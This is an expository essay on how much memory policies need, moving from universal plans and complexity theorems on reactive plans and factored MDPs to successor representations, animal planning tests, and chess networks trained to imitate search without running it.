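Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions that can arise in play. The game is over in 958 of them, so a table of moves for both sides needs 4,520 rows. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10⁴³ positions, counting the ways to place all 32 pieces and ignoring captures and promotions. The computer scientist John Tromp's later estimate, which allows for both, is about 5 × 10⁴⁴. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Tromp's exact count of the legal ones, finished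 in 2016, is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is something like 10⁸⁰.

Even these figures are too low for chess and Go, because the state includes some of the game's history as well as the board. A chess player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and many versions of the rules of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier position. A complete table would therefore need separate rows for games that reached the same board by different sequences of moves.

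A table with one row per state is the longest sensible way to write a policy, and some policies can be written much more briefly. For example, "always go left" is a policy for a world of any size and takes three words. The number of states therefore does not determine how much an agent has to store.

### The debate over universal plans

In 1987 the computer scientist Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots in unpredictable surroundings should carry "universal plans". Designers would analyse all the possible situations beforehand and store what to do in each. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wanders about and knocks them over. A conventional plan, a list of actions to carry out in order, fails at the first interference, while a universal plan has an entry for whatever the baby does. *Pengi*, published the same year by Philip Agre and David Chapman, described a program that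 carried on "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world.

Matthew Ginsberg, a researcher at Stanford University, attacked the whole approach in *Universal Planning* (1989). *AI Magazine* printed the article in Vol. 10, No. 4, along with replies by Chapman and Schoppers and his answer to both. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, meaning actions that the agent can carry out at once. "Think about your situation and decide what to do" does not count as one, because allowing it would make an ordinary planner a universal plan. A universal plan in this sense is a deterministic policy. Ginsberg ignored the computation needed to find the policy and asked only how much space it would take to store.

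He considered a robot with n sensors, each of which reads yes or no. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. In the simplest case the robot only has to decide whether to act, so the table has two possible entries for each situation, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) plans. With ten sensors there are 1,024 situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ plans, a number with 309 digits.

A plan may have a shorter description than its table, so Ginsberg also allowed logic circuits. A gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and gives one output, and there are 16 types of gate, because there are 16 ways to assign an output to the four input combinations. To describe a circuit of g gates, one has to give the type of each gate and the source of each connection. There are 2g + 1 connections, two into each gate and one into the motor, and each comes from one of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most

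16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

circuits with g gates. With n = 10, the formula gives about 2¹⁰¹⁹ for 62 gates, which is fewer than the number of plans, and about 2¹⁰³⁸ for 63 gates, which is more. If circuits are to express every plan, some of them must have at least 63 gates. Ginsberg's own equation adds up the circuits of all sizes up to g, but this does not change the answer.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed by Ginsberg's formula |
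|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 30,986 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 20 million |

The figures apply to nearly every plan, as well as to the worst one. With ten sensors, all the circuits of up to 57 gates together implement fewer than one plan in 10²⁹. Allowing more actions does not make the problem easier. Ginsberg described the growth as "on the order of 2ⁿ". This is slightly too high, since the formula grows roughly as 2ⁿ/(2n), but that is still exponential. He concluded that an agent must do some of its thinking when it acts.

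The argument is mathematically correct, but it applies to typical plans, which look as if someone had tossed a coin to fill in each row. A useful plan may be much simpler. For example, with ten sensors, the plan "act if any sensor reads yes" needs only nine gates. Ginsberg considered this objection and replied that anyone who relied on it had to show that real problems have such short plans. He thought they had to do this without hiding the difficulty in the sensors. A sensor that detects "you should take action 1 now" makes any plan short, but only by moving the planning into whatever produces the sensor's reading.

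Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for the task, but only by using special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg expected chess to be harder, because moving one piece by one square can change the best move. He also doubted that the example of the baby was a good argument for universal plans. If the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice would depend on things like whose baby it was.

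If Ginsberg's counting argument ruled out compact universal plans, it would seem to rule out planners as well, because a computer that runs a planner is also a collection of gates. Ginsberg answered that people evidently can figure out what to do and that programs might imitate them, but that this would work only because the world behaves predictably. However, a short universal plan might also exist in a predictable world.

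### Caches and a program that stacks blocks

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting argument is a result about arbitrary functions and uses nothing specific to action or planning. It would equally prove that vision is impossible, because a picture with n pixels has exponentially many possible values. Real images have structure that a visual system can exploit, and Chapman expected the same to be true of action.

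Chapman supported this with Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies whatever stack of blocks stands furthest to the right, using a circuit of 152 gates and no list of situations. By coincidence, it shares its name with the machine in Block's thought experiment, which is almost its opposite because it stores every possible conversation.

The circuit receives information about the scene only through a few markers, which it can move. For each marker, the program's visual part reports whether the marker is on a block, the table or empty space, and if it is on a block, gives the block's label.

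1. Put a marker on any block, move it down to the table and back up one block, and then jump right from stack to stack until there is nothing further. The marker is now on the lowest block of the stack to copy.
2. Find a block with the same label and put a second marker on it.
3. Move a third marker to the top of the stack that contains this block. If the second and third markers are not in the same place, put the top block on the table and check again.
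4. Add the cleared block to the copy. Move the first marker up one block. If it is now in empty space, stop, and otherwise go back to step 2.

Chapman demonstrated his program with 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10⁵⁶) arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. An average plan covering that many situations would need more than 10⁵³ gates by Ginsberg's method of counting. Chapman's program uses only 152 because it ignores nearly everything about the arrangement. When it has to dig out a block, for example, it does not matter which blocks are on top.

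Two features of the program complicate the comparison with a table. The marker positions are a form of memory, so the program can act differently on identical sensor readings and is not a universal plan in Ginsberg's terms. A table could still represent it if the marker positions were part of the state. The visual part also does much of the processing, which recalls Ginsberg's complaint about sensors. Chapman answered that its operations are general ones that human vision also seems to have, except for reading letters, and that colours could replace the letters. He admitted that the implementation read the block positions directly from the simulated world instead of from an image.

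Chapman's program is a useful intermediate case in the dispute about planning. It has no model of what its actions lead to and compares no alternatives, so on the computational view it does not plan. But it is a short procedure that somebody worked out, rather than a table in any ordinary sense, which shows that a compact system need not be a planner.

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, presented universal plans as a way to trade memory for time. A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Looking up a reaction is faster on average than working it out, but storing it takes memory. Schoppers thought both extremes undesirable, but argued for using more memory than Ginsberg would. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) took up the distinction between pure reactive plans, which give an action for every situation,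 and cached plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. His original article had not objected to preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies, so he and Schoppers differed partly in degree.

Schoppers (1994) later objected, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, that the count treats the sensors as independent, whereas many combinations of readings cannot occur. The average plan grows as w/log w, where w is the number of situations that can occur. But in a world of N blocks, which has about Nᴺ situations, his actual universal plans grew only as N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729, although the real plan sizes also depend on constants that these formulas leave out.

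He traced the saving to variables. A rule such as "if any block x is on top of the one you want, move x to the table" covers every choice of x, while a plain table needs a separate row for each. His general formula for plans with variables is

(w/log w)ᵏ, where k = 1 / logₚ(p + (b − 1)v)

Here p is the number of conditions an action requires, v is the number of those that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable can stand for. With p = 3, v = 1 and b = 9, k is about 0.46, which reduces a million to under 600. Without variables (v = 0), k is 1 and there is no reduction.

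### Small, fast and complete

These examples and averages left open whether every problem with a short description has a short universal plan. Jonsson and Backstrom answered this question in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996). They called a universal plan acceptance-complete if it reaches the goal in a finite number of steps from every state from which the goal can be reached. Under an unproven but widely held assumption, they proved that some families of planning problems have no acceptance-complete universal plan that is both small and fast. A plan is small and fast in this sense if its memory and running time are polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

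Their proof turns a puzzle called 3SAT into a planning problem. In 3SAT, one has to choose true or false for each of n variables so that every clause in a list is true. A clause has the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and there are at most 8n³ possible clauses. In the planning problem, one kind of action permanently sets a variable to true or false. Another ticks off a clause once one of its three conditions holds. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked off, and the clauses that are not in the puzzle are already ticked off in the starting state. The actions and the goal therefore depend only on n, while the starting state depends on which clauses are in the puzzle.

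An acceptance-complete plan cannot undo a setting, so it never sets a variable in a way that makes a solvable puzzle unsolvable. If a puzzle with n variables has a solution, following the plan therefore solves it in at most 8n³ + 2n steps, or 8,020 steps for ten variables. If the plan were always small and fast, then for each n, a small and fast program would solve 3SAT. By a theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes, would then collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists think does not happen.

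The problem disappears if a plan need not be both small and fast. Jonsson and Backstrom give two universal plans that always work. One is a complete table arranged as a decision tree, which is fast to use but exponentially large. The other is a planner that searches for a shortest plan at every step, carries out its first action and discards the rest. This planner is small because the same program serves every problem, but it may take exponentially long to choose an action.

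If an agent replans after every action, its planner has to look for shortest plans, or the agent may never reach its goal. In their example, an agent wants to switch p on and can also switch an irrelevant q on or off. Suppose the planner produces "switch q off, then switch p on" when q is on, and "switch q on, then switch p on" when q is off. Either plan would work if the agent carried it out in full, but an agent that carries out only the first action before planning again will switch q on and off forever.

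The need for shortest plans also explains why Chapman's result does not conflict with the theorems. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, proved that finding an optimal plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, so there is no fast general method if P and NP differ. Jonsson and Backstrom also report a theorem by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption, some block-stacking goal has no small and fast universal plan that always gives the shortest sequence of moves. Chapman's program puts the blocks in the right order, but nothing in its procedure minimises the number of moves, which an optimal policy would have to do under a discounted reward.

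### A short model without a short policy

The most general result of this kind came from Allender, Arora and colleagues in 2002. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* considered factored MDPs, in which a state is a list of separate components and the next value of each component depends on only a few of the present ones. This makes the model short. Suppose a problem has 20 yes-or-no components, and the next value of each depends on three of them and on a choice between two actions. The problem has over a million states, but the model consists of 20 × 16 = 320 probabilities.

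Earlier work had shown that computing an optimal policy from such a model is hard, but a short policy might still always exist and merely be hard to find. A three-colouring of a network, for example, is short to write down if one exists, but finding it may take very long. Allender and colleagues proved that a short policy does not always exist. There is a family of factored MDPs in which, for any polynomial limit on circuit size, infinitely many members have no circuit within that limit that computes a roughly optimal policy, or even one that achieves a polynomially small fraction of the best return.

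The theorem assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. Nobody has proved the assumption, but most complexity theorists believe it.

The construction uses a game between two characters, Arthur and Merlin. Arthur has limited computing power and a coin, while Merlin can compute anything. Merlin wants to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is yes. Arthur sends him random challenges, checks the replies, and then accepts or rejects. If the question is whether a network can be coloured with three colours, for example, Arthur might pick a random link and ask for the colours at its two ends. If the answer is yes, Merlin can reply in a way that always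 makes Arthur accept, and if it is no, Arthur rejects with overwhelming probability whatever Merlin replies. Earlier theorists had shown that every problem in PSPACE has a game like this. The proof then goes in these steps.

1. Choose a problem in PSPACE that is not in P/poly. The assumption guarantees that there is one. Take the Arthur-Merlin game for it.
2. Let the state of the MDP be a complete snapshot of Arthur's computation, written as a string of bits. The question itself is part of the starting state.
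3. Let the agent play Merlin. It has two actions, sending Arthur a 0 or a 1. When Arthur is tossing a coin or calculating, the action makes no difference.
4. Give a reward only when Arthur accepts. The best expected return from a starting state is then the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly, which is 1 if the answer is yes and almost 0 if it is no.
5. Each bit of Arthur's next snapshot depends on only a few bits of the present one, because a simple computer changes its memory in one place at a time. The MDP is therefore factored and its model is short.
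6. Suppose that a small circuit computed a good policy for this MDP. Let it play Merlin's part against a simulated Arthur many times, and answer yes if Arthur ever accepts. The simulation is cheap, so the circuit and the simulated Arthur together form a small circuit that solves the original problem, with some random bits that can be fixed in advance. By step 1, no such circuit exists.

The last step would work even with a poor policy. If the circuit achieved only 1 per cent of the best return, Arthur would accept about one game in a hundred when the answer was yes. The chance that he never accepted in 1,000 games would then be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. When the answer is no, his chance of accepting remains very small even over 1,000 games. Using a known result on average difficulty, Allender and colleagues add that every small circuit must do badly from many starting states, not just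 a few contrived ones.

The theorem applies to planners as well as tables, because it covers every circuit of polynomial size. A program that runs for a polynomial number of steps can be unrolled into such a circuit, with the model wired in. If a polynomial-time planner chose good actions in these MDPs, it would therefore be one of the small circuits that the theorem rules out. To succeed, a planner would need more than polynomial time, and a table would need more than polynomial size. The theorem shows that an MDP with a short model may have no short policy, but it doesn't follow that a capable agent must keep the model and plan with it.

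Classical planning has a similar limit. Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. A general planner that always gives the right answer will therefore be slow on some problems unless P = PSPACE, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

### Shallow circuits

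Some later results concern the depth of a circuit, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. These results are more relevant to neural networks, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024) asked whether a circuit can compute a problem's model, and whether it can compute the optimal action values, if its depth stays constant and its size stays polynomial as the problem grows. The gates may have any number of inputs.

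Their simplest example has a string of n bits as its state. In each action the agent picks two bits and flips them, and it gets a reward when all the bits are 0. A shallow circuit can represent both the transition rule and the reward rule. But flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward in one move from 1001 but can never reach it from 1011. The optimal value of a state is therefore above zero exactly when its number of 1s is even, and theorists have known since the 1980s that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute whether that number is even. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of MDPs in which some bits of the state control which other bits an action can flip.

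Unlike the theorem of Allender and colleagues, this result needs no unproven assumption, but it rules out much less. If the depth may grow slightly with n, a circuit of n − 1 gates can compute whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The result also concerns values, not policies. In the bit-flipping problem, even a shallow circuit can compute an optimal policy, which is to flip the first two 1s. This policy is optimal even though the agent cannot tell whether it will succeed, because no action can lead to success when the number of 1s is odd.

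Zhu and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate the models and the action values of five simulated robots. The errors were consistently larger for the action values. This agrees with the theory, but the "optimal" values were approximations taken from another trained agent.

Their interest in these sizes came from asking why agents that learn a model often need less experience than agents that learn values or a policy directly. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) had proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that the difference can be exponential. In their family of factored MDPs, a learner that chooses among candidate models needs a number of trials polynomial in H, the length of an episode. Learners that see the states only through a set of candidate value functions or policies need on the order of 2ᴴ trials, or about a billion for H = 30. The model learner has an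 advantage partly because it starts with more information, since a list of candidates that includes the true model is more informative than a list that includes the optimal policy. A richer set of value functions can remove the other learners' disadvantage.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, considered the gap that Zhu and colleagues had found too small to be significant, and added policies to the comparison. They built MDPs based on 3SAT in which a shallow circuit can represent the model, but computing an optimal policy or its value is NP-complete. In another family, based on evaluating a given logic circuit, shallow circuits can easily represent both the model and the optimal policy, and only the values are hard. They extend both results to neural networks with a constant number of layers and polynomial width. They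 suggest from these results that the model may be the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the values.

This order cannot hold for every problem. In a game with extremely complicated weather, an agent might earn a reward for going left and nothing for going right, whatever the weather. A model of the game has to include the weather, but the optimal policy is "always go left". An agent trained on this game could play perfectly without a model, and the agent's size would not show whether its world was simple or complicated.

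## Policies that approximate search without carrying it out

Of three agents of the same size, one may store which action to take, another the value of each action, and the third how the world works. All three may make the same choices while the world stays as it was during training, but their choices can differ once something changes. The key-and-door problem is small enough that we can trace exactly how.

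### Stored actions, values, visits and models

The agents at the locked door have so far stored actions, values or a model to search.

Between stored values and a searchable model lies the successor representation, which the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. An agent of this kind stores predictions of where it will go. For each state s and action a, it keeps the number of times it can expect to arrive in each state s′ afterwards, with later arrivals discounted:

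M(s, a, s′) = Pr(S₁ = s′) + γ Pr(S₂ = s′) + γ² Pr(S₃ = s′) + …

Here Sₖ is the state after k steps, and the agent follows its usual policy after the first action. The agent stores the rewards separately. The value of the action is the sum of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′) over all states s′, where r(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′. For the optimal policy at the locked door, with γ = 0.9, the stored numbers are as follows.

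| State and action | Arrivals in B without the key | Arrivals in A with the key | Arrivals in B with the key | Arrivals beyond the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B without the key, left | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B without the key, right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| A with the key, left | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| A with the key, right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B with the key, left | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B with the key, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

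The only reward is 1, for arriving beyond the door, so the last column also lists the action values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a way to get some of the flexibility of planning with less computation at decision time. The agent computes one sum for each action and doesn't simulate future steps.

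### An unlocked door and a missing reward

Suppose somebody unlocks the door while the agent is in B without the key. A planner whose model includes the change walks straight through and gets 1. An agent with stored actions goes left as before, comes back with a key it no longer needs, and gets 0.81.

The agents with stored values or stored visits also go left. Both still assign "right" the value 0.729, which dates from when the door was locked, and neither has a separate entry for the lock that anyone could correct. Either could learn from the result of pushing the door, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will never push it.

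If the door is locked again and the reward for going through it is removed, the agent with stored actions still fetches the key and leaves, for no reward. The agent with stored values does the same, and if it learns only from one step to the next, its first trip corrects only the value of the last step. The agent with the successor representation changes a single number, the reward beyond the door, from 1 to 0. All six of its action values become 0 at once, so it has no reason to prefer either action. The planner's search gives the same result.

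The successor representation can still give wrong values after a reward changes, because its stored visits assume the old policy. In the variant where every step ending in A brings 0.2, the agent in A calculates 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01 for staying and 0.9 for leaving. It correctly stays, but it underestimates the value of staying for ever, which is 2. If the reward in A is 0.15, an agent that starts in B with the key calculates 0.96 for going back to A and 1 for the door. It chooses the door and misses the 1.5 it could have collected by returning to A and staying there.

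If we add a new state, cell C, to the left of A and put the agent there, the best action is right. Its value is 0.81 because the door is three steps away. The first three agents have no row for C. The planner needs only the outcome of each action from C and can compute the rest from what it already has.

| What the agent stores | What it computes when it acts | Adapts at once to a changed reward | To a changed transition | To a new state |
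|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action for each state | nothing beyond the lookup | no | no | no |
| A value for each action | which value is largest | no | no | no |
| Expected visits, and rewards | a weighted sum for each action | yes, with some errors | no | no |
| A model | the consequences of sequences of actions | yes | yes, once the model includes it | yes, once the model includes it |

The table leaves out the agent that stores a value for each state and uses a model to look one step ahead. When the door is unlocked, this agent finds a reward of 1 on the right and takes it. When the reward is gone, it moves back and forth between A and B forever. In B with the key, it finds nothing on the right, but A still has a stored value of 0.9, so it goes back to A. B with the key still has a stored value of 1, so the agent then returns to B. The successor representation copes with the missing reward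 but fails with the unlocked door, so it would be hard to say which of the two is closer to a planner.

### Devaluation and the detour

Psychologists used changes like these to tell planning from habit in animals long before anyone applied them to programs. The best-known test is outcome devaluation, which Anthony Dickinson and colleagues developed in the 1980s. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a typical version. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers food of a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one of the foods unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, the experimenter returns the animal to both levers, which no longer deliver food.

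The last condition prevents the animal from learning anything new by pressing. If it avoids the lever for the spoiled food, it must have some information about which food each lever brings. An animal that had stored only how rewarding each lever had been would press both equally. If it keeps pressing the second lever, it has not simply lost its appetite. Animals usually pass the test after moderate training, and psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. After long training under suitable conditions, they may go on pressing for food they no longer want, which psychologists call habitual behaviour.

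Devaluation changes a reward, so an agent with a successor representation would pass the test without having a model to search. Russek and colleagues therefore distinguish devaluation from tests that change a transition. In the psychologist Edward Tolman's detour experiments, a rat learns the shortest route through a maze, and a barrier then blocks that route. A planner that has seen the barrier can choose the new shortest route on its next run, but an agent with a basic successor representation cannot, because its predictions still include the blocked passage. Russek and colleagues propose either recomputing the predictions at the moment of choice or updating them between choices by replaying stored experience. Both methods require some of the computation that storing the predictions had avoided.

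### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment gives only one change of behaviour. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that tests for planning on every trial, described in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). A person first chooses A or B. Choice A leads to state a in 70 per cent of trials and to state b in the rest, while choice B leads to b in 70 per cent and to a in the rest. In either state the person then chooses between two options, each of which pays out with a probability that drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

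Trials with an unusual transition help distinguish planning from trial-and-error learning. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in b and wins. A trial-and-error learner strengthens A because it came before the reward. A planner raises its estimate of b and favors B, which is more likely to lead there. If the estimate for b rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and a stays at 0.5, then B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and A is worth 0.53. The planner therefore switches to B, while the trial-and-error learner stays with A. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both influences.

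Planning gives almost no advantage on the task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple trial-and-error learner on 55.8 per cent, while random choice wins half the time. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found little advantage in simulations. Researchers who wanted to use the task with animals needed a version that rewarded planning more, so Akam and colleagues studied a simplified one. The usual transition happens in 80 per cent of trials, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap from time to time. In this version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the simple learner on 59.4 per cent.

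But other agents can produce the planner's pattern here without looking ahead. One uses the result of the last trial as a cue, choosing A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B otherwise. This rule is a table with four rows, and it switches after an unusual win just as a planner does. Until the next swap, it picks the better action 80 per cent of the time and wins on about 61 per cent of trials, which is more than the simple learner does. Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from a planner by looking at earlier trials, because its choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's estimates build up over many.

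Their more sophisticated agent keeps a probability for each of two hypotheses, that a is currently the good state or b is, and updates it after every trial. A fixed rule then turns the probability into a choice. This rule is a table of beliefs, like the one for the agent with the key detector. The agent won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked much the same even in the longer analysis, but fitting complete models of both agents to the data distinguished them.

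These results make passing the test weaker evidence of planning than it first seemed, because the experimenter cannot be sure which features of the situation the subject treats as its state. They come from simulated agents, though, so they do not show that any animal uses such habits. A different change, making A lead mostly to b, would expose both habits, because their fixed rules would then choose wrongly while a planner with the new transitions would not.

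### Networks that learn from search

None of these small agents could play chess from a lookup table, because a chess policy has to cover positions that nobody has stored. Amortised search is one way to get such a policy. It trains a network to output directly the answers that a search would have found, so most of the search computation happens during training.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, repeats this process in a cycle. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result.

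1. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, typically several hundred. It prefers moves that the network considers likely, moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that it has seldom tried. It judges the positions it reaches by the network's estimates.
2. It counts how often the search tried each move from the current position, plays one of the most visited, and continues to the end of the game.
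3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the shares of visits, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next searches.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A search of 600 explorations then visits them 60, 60 and 480 times, because the third wins a piece a few moves later. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards 10, 10 and 80 per cent. After many similar positions, the network may propose such a move immediately, and the next search can start from that proposal and look further. One name for this cycle is expert iteration (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

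They also measured how much a trained network loses without its search. They tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model, on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and a small version of Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0 and the complete program got 100. A version that searched during training but not afterwards reached a median of 90.3, while one whose training looked only one step ahead reached 46.7. Search was thus mainly useful for producing a good policy, though it remained important afterwards in Go and in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

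The planner did well with the door, but another of their results shows the limits of planning. They gave agents in a maze game new mazes and a perfect simulator to search with. Searching helped, but the agents still did far worse than they would have after training on those mazes. A practical planner stops before its search is complete and relies on stored estimates, which may be wrong in a new maze, as they were for the agent that ran back and forth with its key.

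### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea with a fixed teacher in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search, spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken 8,864 days without parallel computing.

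They used these values to train transformers, the type of network also used in language models. The largest had 270 million weights. The network receives a position and a move, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges the chance of winning falls in. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. The program therefore belongs with the agents that store action values, except that it uses a network to estimate the values instead of looking them up in a list.

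The network can hardly be a lookup table. Its training set covers about one in 10³⁶ of the possible chess positions, and it has less than one weight for every 50 values it learned from. The largest network found the whole sequence of correct moves in 95.4 per cent of the puzzles in the main test, though only 1.33 per cent of those puzzles began from a position in the training set.

In fast games on Lichess, the network was rated 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. (On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of ten points to one.) Ruoss and colleagues call the first figure grandmaster level. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost games that programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings may be on different scales, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026),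 in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" because the network's results against people come almost entirely from fast online games. In a tournament between programs, the teacher was rated 2711, so the network had not learned everything that the search could find.

Two of its failures come from how it stores its policy. The network receives only the current board, so it cannot tell that a draw by repetition is coming. It may also fail to finish games it is winning easily, because mate in three and mate in five both count as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so it may start on one and then switch to the other. The same kind of tie kept an agent without discounting at the locked door. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetition, and used Stockfish to choose among the five best moves when all of them looked certain to win. The version that played people on Lichess therefore seems to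 have had some help from search, though only in games it was already winning.

They also trained smaller networks to predict either the best move or the value of a position. On a set of puzzles, the network that predicted moves solved 65.7 per cent, the one that predicted position values solved 77.5 per cent with one step of look-ahead, and the one that predicted action values solved 83.3 per cent. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, because a position has about 30 legal moves and so provides about 30 action values but only one best move. The scores are therefore weak evidence for storing values instead of actions.

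### Later networks and what search still adds

By 2026 other networks had overtaken the one by Ruoss and colleagues. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million weights on games that the open-source program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. The network's design follows the geometry of the board. On a scale that puts the network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299, Chessformer reached 2374 with a single run per move, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move. The single run needs about a fiftieth of the computation that the network of Ruoss and colleagues uses.

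These ratings are rough. *CHSM8* (2026) re-rated the networks of Ruoss and colleagues by playing them against Stockfish, and put the largest at 2505 and the middle-sized one, with 136 million weights, at 2584, reversing their original order.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that an agent that will play without search should not be trained to imitate one. A move may be best only if the player finds a difficult reply two moves later. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they contain few of the positions the network reaches in its own play. They trained a Leela network further by self-play without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. When they trained it on puzzles alone, it improved even more at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points. Skill at positions with one clearly winning move is therefore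 not a reliable measure of playing strength, even though such positions seem to test foresight most directly.

Search at decision time still improves performance a great deal. The largest difference is in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which compared the same network's play with and without 100,000 searches per move.

| Network | Rating alone | Rating with search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
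| AlphaZero, move probabilities | 1777 | 2470 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities | 2292 | 2858 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | *CHSM8* |
| A self-play network | 1658 | 3251 | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* |

Ratings from different sources are not comparable, but the differences within a row are. With a gap of 1,593 points, the network alone would be expected to score about one point in 10,000 games against the same network with search. More search brings diminishing returns, however, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

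### Changing the game

The comparison with the locked door suggests that changing the starting position or the aim of the game would be a harder test than more ordinary chess. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran such a test on a network of 270 million weights that they trained to predict Stockfish's best move. It was much weaker than the network of Ruoss and colleagues, but still made legal moves in every ordinary test position.

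The first test used Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. The network's moves were legal in 96.45 per cent of the new starting positions. Another test used Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. About 96 per cent of the network's moves were legal, although it had never seen a board like this, so the rules for moving pieces had evidently carried over.

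The network's strategy carried over less well. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde it came last, against versions of a related program. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces is a good idea in both Horde and ordinary chess. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the searching program had the rules of Horde built in, including the new aim, and the network had no input that could specify that aim. But this is also the practical difference between the network and the searching program, as it was between the table and the minimax player when the rule of tic-tac-toe was reversed.

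### Whether such policies plan

People can also play without visible search. A strong chess player may glance at a position she has never seen and, without being aware of any alternatives, immediately make the move she would have chosen after ten minutes' thought. Whether she planned the move depends on which definition of planning we choose, as it does for the networks.

If planning is a pattern in an agent's behaviour, then the player planned her move, and a network plans wherever its moves match those of a search. The match must also hold in altered situations, where it is only partial. The network of Mészáros and colleagues would count as planning in ordinary chess, less clearly in Chess960 and hardly at all in Horde. Someone who takes this view must accept that the player planned a move even though she truthfully reports having considered nothing. They must also be ready to withdraw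 that claim if a small rule change that a calculating player would allow for makes her blunder.

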